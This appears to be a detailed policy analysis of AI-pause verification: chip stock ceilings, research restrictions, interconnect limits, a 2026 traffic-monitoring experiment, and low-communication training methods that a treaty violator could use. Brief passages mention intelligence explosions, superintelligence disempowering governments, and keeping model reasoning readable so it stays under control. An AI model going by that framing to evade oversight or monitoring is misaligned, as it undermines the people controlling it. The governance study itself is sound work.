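| 1.5-fold | 8 months | 5 months | 3.6 months | 12,000 |
| 2-fold | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks | 5,000 |
| 3-fold | 4 months | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 1,500 |

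The threefold rate is the best-known estimate, but it is an average over past years and may no longer hold. Ho and colleagues published it before OpenAI released o1, so it can't include gains from training models to reason at length. An average also doesn't show sudden jumps, and another advance as large as the transformer would cut a one-year margin to seven weeks, perhaps without warning.

But a limit on chips might slow the research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) include this dependence in their model of AI progress in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI can complete, and derive that its growth must be proportional to the growth of compute. Taken literally, this means that freezing the stock of chips would eventually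 stop the erosion too.

But the model rules out by assumption that AI could improve its own software ever faster without more chips, the outcome many supporters of a pause fear most. Whitfill and colleagues also describe their experimental evidence as limited. It is reasonable to expect some slowing under a ceiling, but risky to rely on that slowing when setting one.

Algorithms could improve much more slowly under a full halt. In an online discussion of Plan A, a member of the AI Futures Project gave the hypothetical example of a secret project that improved algorithms 10- to 100-fold over a decade while everyone else had stopped. That is about 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year, close to the top row of the table.

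### Restricting research

MIRI's response is to restrict the research itself. The list in If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* covers:

- better methods for creating frontier models, including methods that make AI cheaper to develop or run
- training spread over many sites, or designed for consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- better AI chips and better ways to make them.

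A new international agency would classify this work as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled research if they made it available for review. Governments would have to prevent banned research and stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing it.

The case for such broad rules is that a limit on chips addresses only one source of progress. Scher and colleagues worry about steady improvement, sudden jumps, and entirely different kinds of AI that might need so little computation that no ceiling would matter. Even rules that only partly succeeded would help, since by the table's figures, slowing progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year would leave a margin of 3.6 months after three years instead of two weeks.

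Enforcement would depend on monitoring people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. At monitored sites, inspectors would check that training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of banned work. These checks would miss small experiments, since MIRI's draft leaves runs below 10²² FLOP unmonitored.

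Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and concede that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They hope to keep the rules narrow and would exempt applications such as self-driving cars. They cite controls on nuclear research as a precedent, but US law on such controls is unsettled. In 1979 the American government sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a ban violates free speech.

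The restrictions would also make a low ceiling harder for the public to tolerate. Better software normally lets the same chips serve more people every year, but Article VIII covers research that makes AI more efficient to use. If the agency banned that research, a country with 40,000 H100-equivalents might be stuck at around 47 million users. The agency could classify the research as controlled instead, but methods that make inference more efficient can also help with training, especially reinforcement learning.

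In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander argues that stopping algorithmic progress completely could require measures that seem authoritarian or slow economic growth. He prefers to take some easy steps to slow algorithmic progress and finish the safety work within a few decades, before people can train dangerous AI on an ordinary university's equipment.

### Whether to let the stock grow during a pause

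Plan A has no stock ceiling. It holds back software and lets the number of chips grow enormously. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares those chips to dry tinder piled in a city threatened by fire. If the deal held, the extra compute could help make AI safer. If it collapsed, the same chips would make the race that followed much faster than it would have been without a deal.

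Forethought calculates from the AI Futures Project's figures that compute would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. It also reports the project's estimate that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves at an accelerating rate, would go five times as fast with ten times as much compute. Kokotajlo guessed on a Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that ten times as much compute would make research only about three times as fast. The table applies both figures to an explosion that would have taken a year with the chips of 2030.

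| Year the deal collapses | Compute relative to 2030 | Duration at 5 times faster per tenfold | Duration at 3 times faster per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

The shortest times are hard to believe. A reader who commented on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some steps take a fixed time however many chips are available. If researchers have to wait a week for the result of an experiment, more compute won't shorten the wait, and fitting a year of progress into a day would mean avoiding nearly every such delay. But this objection is weaker against the 2033 figures, and even 41 days would leave other governments very little time.

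Forethought adds two complications. First, Plan A lets companies research new algorithms if they publish them, and the governments in the deal then decide which are too dangerous to use. A government that broke the deal could start using all the prohibited algorithms at once. Second, more countries and companies would have enough chips for an intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to start one for fear that another would do so first.

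How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. Forethought accepts that if extinction were already 99% likely, a faster explosion could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were 10%, because a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, Plan A would create a new danger by supplying the missing chips.

The AI Futures Project's main answer is a safeguard it calls mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal broke down, the United States and China would destroy each other's new data centres, using the remote locks or the placement of sites abroad, leaving each country with roughly the chips it had at the start. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A could work without this safeguard but would be riskier.

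Davidson doubts that a government would enforce the deal by destroying its rival's data centres, because it would expect to lose its own in return. The fear of retaliation that discourages nuclear attacks would therefore weaken the deal. The rival could also rebuild quickly unless the attack included its chip factories and the robots that could build more. By the late 2030s, that might mean destroying most of the physical economy.

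When 80,000 Hours put this objection to Kokotajlo, he said that the cost is high on purpose, so that no government would use the threat in a trade dispute. He argued that a government would still act if it expected a rival's superintelligence to disempower it. He conceded that a government that thought the project was probably safe might not act, and might be wrong about the safety. He considers even that outcome better than the present race, because governments would have had several years to study the danger. This is a fair argument that Plan A is better than no deal, but it doesn't show that the number of chips should grow in the meantime.

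Kokotajlo gives several reasons for letting them grow:

- Governments can destroy data centres, but they can't make people forget an algorithm.
- A safe way of building AI may need far more computation. If it needs ten times as much, developers with a growing fleet could absorb the cost within a year or two.
- Larger versions of familiar models are probably less dangerous than new designs, which could break the methods that keep existing AI under control.
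- More chips would allow more economic growth.

The choice between readable and unreadable reasoning illustrates the second and third reasons. Many current models write out their reasoning in words, which people can check. A more efficient design might reason in internal numbers that nobody can read, sometimes called neuralese. Developers with plenty of chips could keep using readable reasoning even if it were less efficient. Forethought agrees that this is a big advantage of adding compute.

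Even so, Forethought leans towards the opposite plan, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. Its main argument is that this plan is easier to reverse. Governments could allow more chips later if software turned out to be the more dangerous route, but if they started with chips, they would find it very hard to destroy them once the economy depended on them. Kokotajlo called the plan a very reasonable alternative and said he would be "very happy" with it.

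Both sides therefore claim that their own plan is easier to reverse. Kokotajlo is right that nobody can undo a discovery, and Forethought is right that governments are reluctant to destroy valuable property. The remote locks make the destruction easier to carry out but don't reduce its cost. A member of the AI Futures Project put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040 at around 50%.

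However, breakout time would still shrink under a freeze on chips if algorithms kept improving. Under Plan A, the stock grows 10,000-fold in ten years, an average of about 2.5-fold a year. If the stock were frozen but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the computation needed for a dangerous model would fall about 59,000-fold in that time. Running time would then fall more under Forethought's alternative than it would from chip growth alone under Plan A. A freeze would help only if algorithmic progress fell well below its historical rate, either because governments held it back or because the freeze itself slowed it, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies.

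Algorithms would also improve somewhat under Plan A, and a violator could combine those improvements with the larger fleet. If the two governments did destroy the new data centres, breakout would probably take longer under Plan A than under a freeze, because each side would return to its old stock with fewer new algorithms. If they didn't, breakout would take longer under a freeze with slow software progress.

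## Interconnect limits: setting them and testing them

An interconnect limit would cap how fast groups of chips can exchange data. It would leave the chips running, whereas a stock ceiling lengthens a banned run by taking chips out of use. Each group could go on answering prompts, but the groups would take much longer to train a large model together. The slowdown factor is how many times longer a run takes under the limit. The example fleet needs 14.5 days for the banned run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so stretching that run to a year would require a slowdown factor of about 25.

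### Why training needs so much more traffic

At each step of ordinary pretraining, every group of chips has to send its whole gradient and receive the average of all the groups' gradients, while a group that answers prompts only takes in and returns text.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate how much more traffic training needs than inference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, its gradient is 1.34 terabytes. If a step takes ten seconds, a group has to send and receive about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second in total, which they round to 10¹¹. For inference, they assume a rack of 72 GPUs that each handle 10,000 tokens per second, at the high end of current speeds. At two bytes per token, the rack's traffic is 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second, or roughly 10⁶. Training therefore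 needs about 100,000 times as much traffic as inference.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart calculated a much larger gap, a factor of 1.5 million, for Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights. Their figure for training, 131 GB per second in each direction, is almost the same as the one for DeepSeek-R1. Their gap is larger because they estimated that inference on a group of 128 H100s used only 85 KB per second, or about 300 tokens per second per chip. Newer chips and more efficient models produce far more text, so a cap that was generous in 2024 could now restrict service to ordinary customers.

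### From the Fixed Set to a draft treaty

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a form of interconnect limit called Fixed Set in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it would work. The manufacturer would assemble chips into a pod and authorise each chip to connect at high speed only to the others in that pod. Links outside the pod would be very slow. The chips would test themselves for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they found any.

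Scher and Thiergart would put the limit in the network equipment around the chips rather than in the chips themselves. Inspectors could then apply it to chips already in use, though they would need access to the data centre. The same year, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) listed data centres exceeding an agreed networking limit among the violations that governments might want to detect.

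The draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has an article on chip use that would let an international agency restrict the bandwidth and latency (data rate and delay) between chips, or between chips and the data centre's network, to tell permitted inference from prohibited training. If the agency still couldn't be confident about what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The article contains no numbers, so the agency's technical staff would have to decide how many chips belong in a group and how much data may enter or leave each group.

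### Choosing the group and the cap

A group has to be large enough to hold a full copy of the biggest permitted model, with room for users' conversations, but too small to do the banned run alone. Scher and Thiergart suggest 128 H100s, the number Meta used for each copy of Llama 3.1 405B during most of its training. Lucid Computing, a company working on ways to verify how chips are used, uses one GB200 rack of 72 GPUs as the group in its design brief *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*.

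Such a rack equals about 180 H100s and would need some 220 years to do the banned run alone. But it could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold in MIRI's draft in just over five months, so inspectors enforcing that threshold would also have to check what happens inside each rack. Google's TPU 8t superpods are a harder case because two of them together could finish the banned run in about eight months. Inspectors would need to cap traffic inside each superpod.

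The cap should be above what inference needs and well below what training needs. Scher and Thiergart give 125 KB per second (1 megabit per second) in each direction, though only as an illustration. They divide the training traffic by 10,000, their rough allowance for training methods that communicate less, which leaves 13.1 MB per second. They then divide by about 100 so that training under the cap would take 100 times as long. The result is still above their estimate of 85 KB per second for inference.

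The table compares three proposed caps, using DeepSeek-R1's gradient and two bytes per token.

| Proposal | Group | Cap | Time to send one gradient | Text tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 125 KB/s | 124 days | 62,500 |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s, in a test | 1 MB/s | 15.5 days | 500,000 |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200 GPUs | 125 MB/s | 3 hours | 62.5 million |

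Any of these caps would stop ordinary pretraining. Even under Lucid's cap, a training step that normally takes ten seconds would take three hours, more than 1,000 times as long. A cap of 5.6 GB per second would be enough to slow training by a factor of 25, and it would still allow thousands of times more bandwidth than text inference uses.

If a violator could cut its traffic 10,000-fold, however, training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would need only about 13 MB per second. Slowing it 25-fold would require a cap of about 0.5 MB per second, which is less than the 1.4 MB per second that a fast rack might use for text. Lucid's cap would not slow this kind of training, as long as each group had enough memory to train a full copy of the model. A GB200 rack has enough, since training DeepSeek-R1 at 16 bytes per weight takes about 11 terabytes and the rack has about 13.

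Scher and Thiergart think text could probably be compressed to less than one bit per token. At one bit, a rack handling 720,000 tokens per second would need 90 KB per second, which fits under even the tightest cap in the table. But the owner would have to install compression on both sides of the boundary, and encrypted or badly formatted traffic would need more bandwidth.

Lucid chose a looser cap so that ordinary customers wouldn't notice it. It estimates that text with encryption and web formatting could reach 5 to 6 MB per second per rack, and prompts full of images 30 to 60 MB per second. Scher and Thiergart suggest that many groups could handle only text, while inspectors keep a closer watch on the groups that handle images and video. That seems better than giving every group a cap loose enough for images.

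A bigger fleet also needs a higher slowdown factor. With 3 million H100-equivalents, the banned run takes 4.8 days, so making it last a year would take a factor of about 76. If the US government seized all of the roughly 35 million in the country and could use them together, it would take a factor of nearly 900. In that case, a factor of 100 would give other governments only 41 days.

### Training a model in slices

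A violator could avoid sending whole gradients by giving each group a different slice of the model's layers, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. The groups would then send each other activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it moves from one layer to the next. Scher and Thiergart consider a developer who claims to be running inference on 128 groups but is training one very deep model across them. Even if the model used unusually short activations of 5,000 numbers, the cap of 125 KB per second would let through only 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the activations 100-fold would raise this to 1,250, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta trained Llama 3.1.

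Lucid Computing would also add a router that sends each request to a random group, so a group that had finished its slice of the work could not choose which group received the result. For a model ten times as large as those the groups normally serve, Lucid estimates a slowdown factor of at least 350. This estimate comes from an analysis that Lucid had an AI model produce, and nobody has tested the design. In the same analysis, the factor could fall to about 25 if the owner decided which groups sat behind which router and compressed the activations well. Lucid therefore wants auditors to control those assignments and reshuffle them regularly.

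### What the cap costs inference across racks

Chips inside a group would communicate as fast as before, so a model that fits in one group would lose little performance, but a model that needs more chips would lose more. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, 2026) gives two reasons why operators spread a model over many chips. Long conversations take a lot of memory, and reading long prompts takes so much arithmetic that operators have to add chips even before the memory runs out. The slides come from Lightmatter, which sells fast optical links and has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasons are sound.

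Suppose an operator splits a model between two racks, with half the layers on each. In Llama 3.1 405B, the activation for one token contains 16,384 numbers, or about 33 KB at two bytes each, compared with two bytes for the token itself. Lucid's cap of 125 MB per second would let about 3,800 tokens per second pass between the racks. Lucid estimates that a single rack can generate about 100,000 tokens per second, so the split model would run at less than 4% of that speed. A cap of 1 MB per second would allow about 30 tokens per second, and 125 KB per second would allow about four, barely enough for one user. A mixture-of-experts model with its experts spread over several racks would be even slower, because activations would cross between racks at many layers instead of one.

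In practice, an interconnect limit also limits the size of the models that people can use. Scher and Thiergart note that negotiators might want this and could choose even smaller groups to achieve it. Otherwise, negotiators will have to enlarge the groups whenever they permit a larger model, which also increases how much training each group can do by itself.

Operators who use separate machines for reading prompts and writing answers would have to keep both kinds in the same group. For example, a boundary between Nvidia's LPX and Vera Rubin racks would cut the LPX racks off from the GPUs they depend on.

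Lucid's design would also require changes to how AI agents work. Agents often search the web or run a program mid-task. They would have to send each such job to a computer outside the group, and the result would come back as a new request. The router would probably send that request to a different group, so the outside computer would have to resend the whole conversation and the new group would have to read it again. Lucid thinks modest engineering could solve most of this for ordinary text services. It expects much more disruption for researchers, who often debug software on the chips themselves or use unusual code.

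### Placing the limiter and loading models

Every cable that leaves a group has to run through a limiter, including the frontend network's cables, which could otherwise carry gradients. If each 72-GPU rack were a group, the example fleet would need limiters for about 5,600 groups. Scher and Thiergart propose equipment with a physical switch between a slow setting of 1 megabit per second and a normal one such as 400 gigabits, so that a camera or a visiting inspector can see which is in use. Lucid Computing suggests that two rival governments could each build a limiter and install them in series. Data would have to pass through both, so neither government would need to trust the other's device.

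Inspectors would also need to look for hidden connections. A concealed radio as fast as a 5G phone, about 500 megabits per second, could carry 500 times as much data as the tightest cap in the table allows. Scher and Thiergart recommend enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

Loading a model requires an exception to the limit, because copying the weights of Llama 3.1 405B onto a group's chips at 125 KB per second would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would let each group use the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. If the network stayed fast for two hours out of every 48, the owner could train normally during those hours, and the example fleet would finish the banned run in just under a year. With a one-hour window, it would take nearly two years. Copying the weights over a single 400-gigabit-per-second link takes about 16 seconds, so a window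 of a minute or two would be enough to load the model.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest passing the weights through a server that inspectors trust. The server would confirm that the owner may use the model before sending the weights on. They also point out that loading weights moves data in only one direction, while ordinary training needs traffic both ways. An equipment maker could therefore let the fast setting carry data only into the group.

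An agreement could also begin with monitoring alone. Programs on each machine would count the data sent and received, and auditors would investigate if the total rose above the agreed level. Monitoring is cheaper than installing limiters, but it would only warn other governments about a banned run without slowing it.

### The July 2026 experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers in Microsoft's cloud, each with two A100s, Nvidia's main data centre chips before the H100. They treated each server as a group. An Ethernet link of 100 gigabits per second joined the two, and a small program on each server recorded its network traffic every 15 seconds.

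For the training tests, they further trained two existing models across both servers, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion weights. Both produced average traffic of 2 to 3 GB per second between the servers. By comparison, a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model answering text prompts produced only about 10 KB per second. Training traffic was therefore at least 200,000 times higher, an even larger gap than they had estimated for DeepSeek-R1.

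They also generated images and short videos. Images caused the most traffic, with peaks of about 700 KB per second when the model received one request every two seconds. Videos caused less, because the chips took longer to produce each one. All the inference tests stayed below 1 MB per second, except while the model was first being loaded. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore proposed an alert threshold of 1 MB per second for their setup, with a second alert if more than 2 GB crossed the link in an hour.

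That threshold would need adjusting for a larger group. A rack of 72 GPUs has 36 times as many chips as one of the test servers. If traffic grew in proportion, generating images would produce peaks of about 25 MB per second, not far below Lucid's estimate for prompts with many images.

The most demanding test used DiLoCo, a low-communication training method in which each group of servers trains separately for many steps before the groups combine their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The servers exchanged no data most of the time, then sent it in bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second. These bursts far exceeded the threshold, so the monitoring system raised an alert.

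However, Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not enforce the limit of 1 MB per second during this test, so it showed that auditors could notice DiLoCo but did not show that the limit would make it impractical. Their rounded figures allow a rough estimate of the slowdown. The ordinary run would have needed about 1.4 hours to send 10 TB at 2 GB per second. Sending DiLoCo's 100 GB at 1 MB per second would take about 28 hours, or 20 times as long. For the example fleet, a factor of 20 would give a little under ten months. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give a factor of 100 as an example of the slowdown from reasonable limits, but they did not measure it.

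They acknowledge other weaknesses in the experiment. They call their version "trivially spoofable" because the company under inspection would run the monitoring program on its own machines and could easily change the numbers. The program watched only the main network connection and the links inside each server, so it would have missed data sent another way. It could also miss short bursts between its 15-second readings, though the hourly total would eventually reveal them.

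Four chips are also a poor substitute for a modern data centre. The text model fitted on a single server, so low traffic between the servers was almost guaranteed. Commercial services spread models over dozens of chips and use techniques that the experiment left out, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they don't know whether inference at a leading company would produce more traffic. They also did not test reinforcement learning, which is largely inference, or methods that train only a small fraction of a model's weights and so send much smaller gradients.

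Still, the experiment showed that the basic monitoring is easy to build. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that it would take a few person-weeks of engineering. They also report that a separate project by Amodo in 2026 built a prototype limiter, which used programmable network cards to restrict traffic at the level of a single tray within a rack. The next useful test would combine the monitoring with a limiter, enforcing a cap on a full rack while one team serves customers and another tries to train.

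### The H800 as a precedent

The United States has already tried limiting the speed of connections between AI chips, though for a different purpose. Its export rule of October 2022 stopped Nvidia from selling China any chip that combined high arithmetic speed with links of 600 GB per second or more. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were basically the same as its A100 and H100 but had slower links. The H800's links ran at about 400 GB per second, compared with 900 for the H100's.

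The slower links did not prevent large training runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, the basis for DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The US Commerce Department concluded that such adapted chips gave China "nearly comparable" ability to train models, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

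In October 2023 the department revised the rule and banned the H800. It stopped using link speed to decide which chips to restrict and used arithmetic speed instead. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the department also added a test of performance density, a chip's arithmetic speed divided by its area, to catch small chips that were as efficient as the best large ones. Another test was whether a chip was designed for data centres.

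Negotiators can learn from this that manufacturers will design products just under a published threshold, and that engineers can work around a moderate loss of speed. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues that the original threshold did not properly account for the kinds of models people could train on chips below it. Anyone setting an interconnect limit could make the same mistake by considering only today's usual training methods.

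But the H800 is little evidence of whether a much tighter cap would work. Lucid's cap allows each chip in a group an average of about 1.7 MB per second in each direction, more than 100,000 times less than an H800's links. Scher and Thiergart's allows about 1 KB. The export rule also applied to a different part of the system. It slowed the links on each chip, which mainly connect chips within a server, and left DeepSeek free to build a fast network between servers. An interconnect limit would slow the network between servers and leave the links within each server alone.

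### Limits that owners can remove

How long an interconnect limit would hold depends on whether it is a rule about the data centre's infrastructure or is built into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says governments could introduce infrastructure rules quickly. It predicts that both kinds of limit would bring modest benefits at first and become less useful as distributed training improves.

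A limit in the network equipment can cover existing chips, but it is easy to undo. Scher and Thiergart see some advantage in this, because governments could relax the limit if large training runs became safe, and might more readily sign an agreement they knew they could leave. They also acknowledge that a change of government could end the agreement quickly, citing the US withdrawal from the Iran deal.

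Software locks on chips may not last long either. *Whack-a-Chip* describes how Nvidia's software prevented direct data transfers between its RTX 4090 gaming GPUs. In June 2024 the startup Tiny Corp. published modified software that enabled these transfers, so anyone with the same GPU could use it.

Limits built into the hardware would be harder to remove. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything a chip sends to other chips and giving decryption keys only to the chips in its group. Nvidia's H100 already has circuits that encrypt data passing between the chip and its server, but the fast links between chips would probably need their own circuits. In a more flexible version, a regulator could raise or lower the number of chips that may connect. This would let an owner run approved training, but a violator might be able to raise the limit by sending false instructions.

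Fixed groups have a practical problem too, because chips in large data centres often break and the owner needs a secure way to replace them. A violator might also not need to break the lock on every chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips could act as a bridge, passing averaged gradients between groups that are supposed to be separate. Even if each lock took months of laboratory work to break, a bridge would make the effort feasible because the violator would have to break only a few.

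Governments can't choose built-in limits yet. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that most proposals for enforcing rules inside chips are still policy ideas, not designs that engineers could build. The limits would also apply only to new chips unless someone found a way to add them to old ones. A government with 350,000 H100-equivalents that lacked the limits, about 1% of the present American stock, could finish the banned run in 41 days using only those chips.

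For now, then, any interconnect limit would probably be one that the owner could remove. A violator would compare the time needed to train under the limit with the time needed to remove it and then train normally:

breakout time = the shorter of (slowdown factor × running time) and (removal time + running time)

For the example fleet, the first term is about a year with a slowdown factor of 25 and about four years with a factor of 100. If inspectors had removed the backend but left the parts nearby, breakout time would be five to 11 weeks with either factor, so a tighter cap would not further delay an owner willing to remove it openly.

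The switch that Scher and Thiergart propose for loading models would make this worse. If the fast backend network stayed in place behind the switch, the owner could change the setting on every group within a day or two. Breakout time would then be close to the 20 to 29 days for a site already wired for training. Inspectors could prevent this by removing the backend network and having models loaded over one slower cable. At 10 gigabits per second, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 11 minutes.

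The one-year and four-year figures apply to an owner who leaves the limiters alone to keep the breach secret. That owner would have to train slowly throughout, while inspectors visited and cameras recorded the equipment. An owner in a hurry would have to tamper with thousands of limiters or install new cables in full view, so the limit would also give other governments an earlier and clearer warning than if the chips could communicate freely.

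## When training needs little communication

An interconnect limit delays a secret run only if training under the limit is slow. Ordinary pretraining would be slow, but for several years researchers have been developing methods that need far less communication between chips, mainly so that people with chips in different places can pool them. Reinforcement learning also needs little communication, because much of it is inference.

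### How groups can train mostly apart

In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica. One round of training has four stages:

1. All the groups start with the same weights.
2. Each group trains on its own share of the data for a set number of steps without contacting the others.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the starting ones. The result, called a pseudo-gradient, records the total change over all those steps.
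4. The groups exchange pseudo-gradients, average them and apply the average to the starting weights.

If the groups exchange updates every 500 steps instead of every step, traffic falls about 500-fold. But the replicas drift apart between exchanges, and if the groups wait too long, averaging their changes gives a poor update to the shared model.

Later methods also shrink each update. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo, which divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes two bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 changes as 32-bit numbers would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Each group keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to its next update, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually gets sent.

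The groups in that run exchanged updates every 30 steps. The compression and the longer interval cut traffic about 4,400-fold compared with sending a 32-bit gradient at every step, or 2,200-fold compared with a 16-bit one. Scher and Thiergart calculated their cap from 16-bit gradients and allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction, which they treated as generous. A real training run has now come within a factor of five of that.

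### The largest public runs

Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, over ordinary internet connections. About 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. They uploaded their updates to cloud storage, and a scoring system selected which ones to include. Lidin and colleagues call it the largest collaborative run of this kind in both computation and model size.

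The table compares it with two earlier internet runs and two models trained in ordinary data centres. The FLOP figures follow the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Where trained | Weights | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
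| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did much better than the earlier internet runs and roughly matched the data-centre models. It scored lower than both data-centre models on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, where it got 80.6% against 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models were trained on different data with different recipes. LLaMA-2-70B also dates from 2023, and developers have since learned a lot about choosing data. The results show that low-communication training can produce a competent model of this size, but not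 how much quality is lost compared with training the same model normally.

Better-controlled evidence comes from a smaller model. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced SparseLoCo, reports a test on a model with 2 billion weights, trained with 16 replicas. The method matched ordinary training while compressing updates 16-fold and exchanging them every 50 steps. Covenant-72B compressed its updates much more. The paper also reports the method's use over the internet for models of 8 billion and 72 billion weights.

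Covenant-72B also took only about a thousandth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the example's banned run, and less than half of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's draft prohibits training. Late in the run, progress levelled off until the developers reduced how far each combined update moved the shared weights. A run a thousand times as large might well meet other problems that nobody has seen yet.

These methods already look useful for a violator whose chips are scattered across several large data centres. The compressed update for a model with a trillion weights would be about 27 GB, which a link of 100 gigabits per second could carry in roughly two seconds. If 30 training steps took five minutes, that delay would hardly matter. The formula for running time assumes that all the chips can work on one run. Low-communication training makes this assumption more reasonable for a fleet spread over many cities,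 provided that nobody limits the links.

### A slowdown of ten or a hundred

An informal online assessment of Plan A's verification methods applies Covenant-72B's figures to a fleet under an interconnect limit. In its example, each rack trains its own copy of a trillion-weight model and can send at most 10 MB per second. If each step takes ten seconds, the 30 steps in each round take five minutes. Sending the 27 GB update then takes about 46 minutes, which the assessment rounds to 50, so each round takes about ten times as long as the computation alone.

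With a slowdown factor of ten, the example fleet would finish the banned run in about 145 days, and a fleet of 3 million H100-equivalents would finish in about seven weeks. It would take a slowdown factor of 25 to make the run last a year on the example fleet.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who ran the July 2026 experiment, suggested a much higher factor of 100 as an illustration. The table uses the assessment's other assumptions throughout and shows that the cap could account for most of the difference between the two figures.

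| Cap per rack | Time to send one update | Slowdown factor | Running time for the example fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 KB/s | 2.5 days | 730 | 29 years |
| 1 MB/s | 7.6 hours | 92 | 3.7 years |
| 3.8 MB/s | 2 hours | 25 | 1 year |
| 10 MB/s | 46 minutes | 10 | 5 months |
| 125 MB/s | 3.7 minutes | 1.7 | 25 days |

At the 1 MB per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed for their setup, the assessment's method gives a factor of 92, close to their 100. On these assumptions, a negotiator who wanted a one-year breakout time could choose a cap of 3.8 MB per second. That is nearly three times what a fast rack needs for plain text, but too little for a rack that generates many images.

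The table assumes a developer can compress updates 146-fold and exchange them every 30 steps without harming a much larger model. The DiLoCo test in the July experiment used 500 steps between exchanges. If that interval also worked with 146-fold compression, the slowdown at 10 MB per second would fall from a factor of ten to about 1.5, and the example fleet would finish in around three weeks.

Ten may also be too low, because the estimate counts the time to send an update but not the time to receive the others. Each participant in Covenant-72B downloaded every other participant's update, which was practical with about 20 of them. The example fleet has about 5,600 racks, and at 10 MB per second, each rack would need nearly six months to download all the others' updates for a single round. The developer would have to combine the updates before the racks downloaded them, but the combined version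 would change many more weights and might not compress as well. If it took one byte per weight, each rack would need 28 hours to receive it, and the slowdown factor would exceed 300.

Memory is another obstacle, because a GB200 rack doesn't have enough to hold a replica of a trillion-weight model during training. SparseLoCo's record of unsent changes takes up still more memory, though Covenant-72B's software moved this record off the GPUs when it wasn't needed.

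Averaging over thousands of racks also brings diminishing returns. At 40% utilisation, the example fleet would process about 670 million tokens in each ten-second step, compared with about 8 million in Covenant-72B. One extrapolation suggests that, in a run on 60 trillion tokens, adding tokens to a step helps less and less beyond about 220 million. That estimate comes from models with at most 3.3 billion weights, so it could be far off at this scale.

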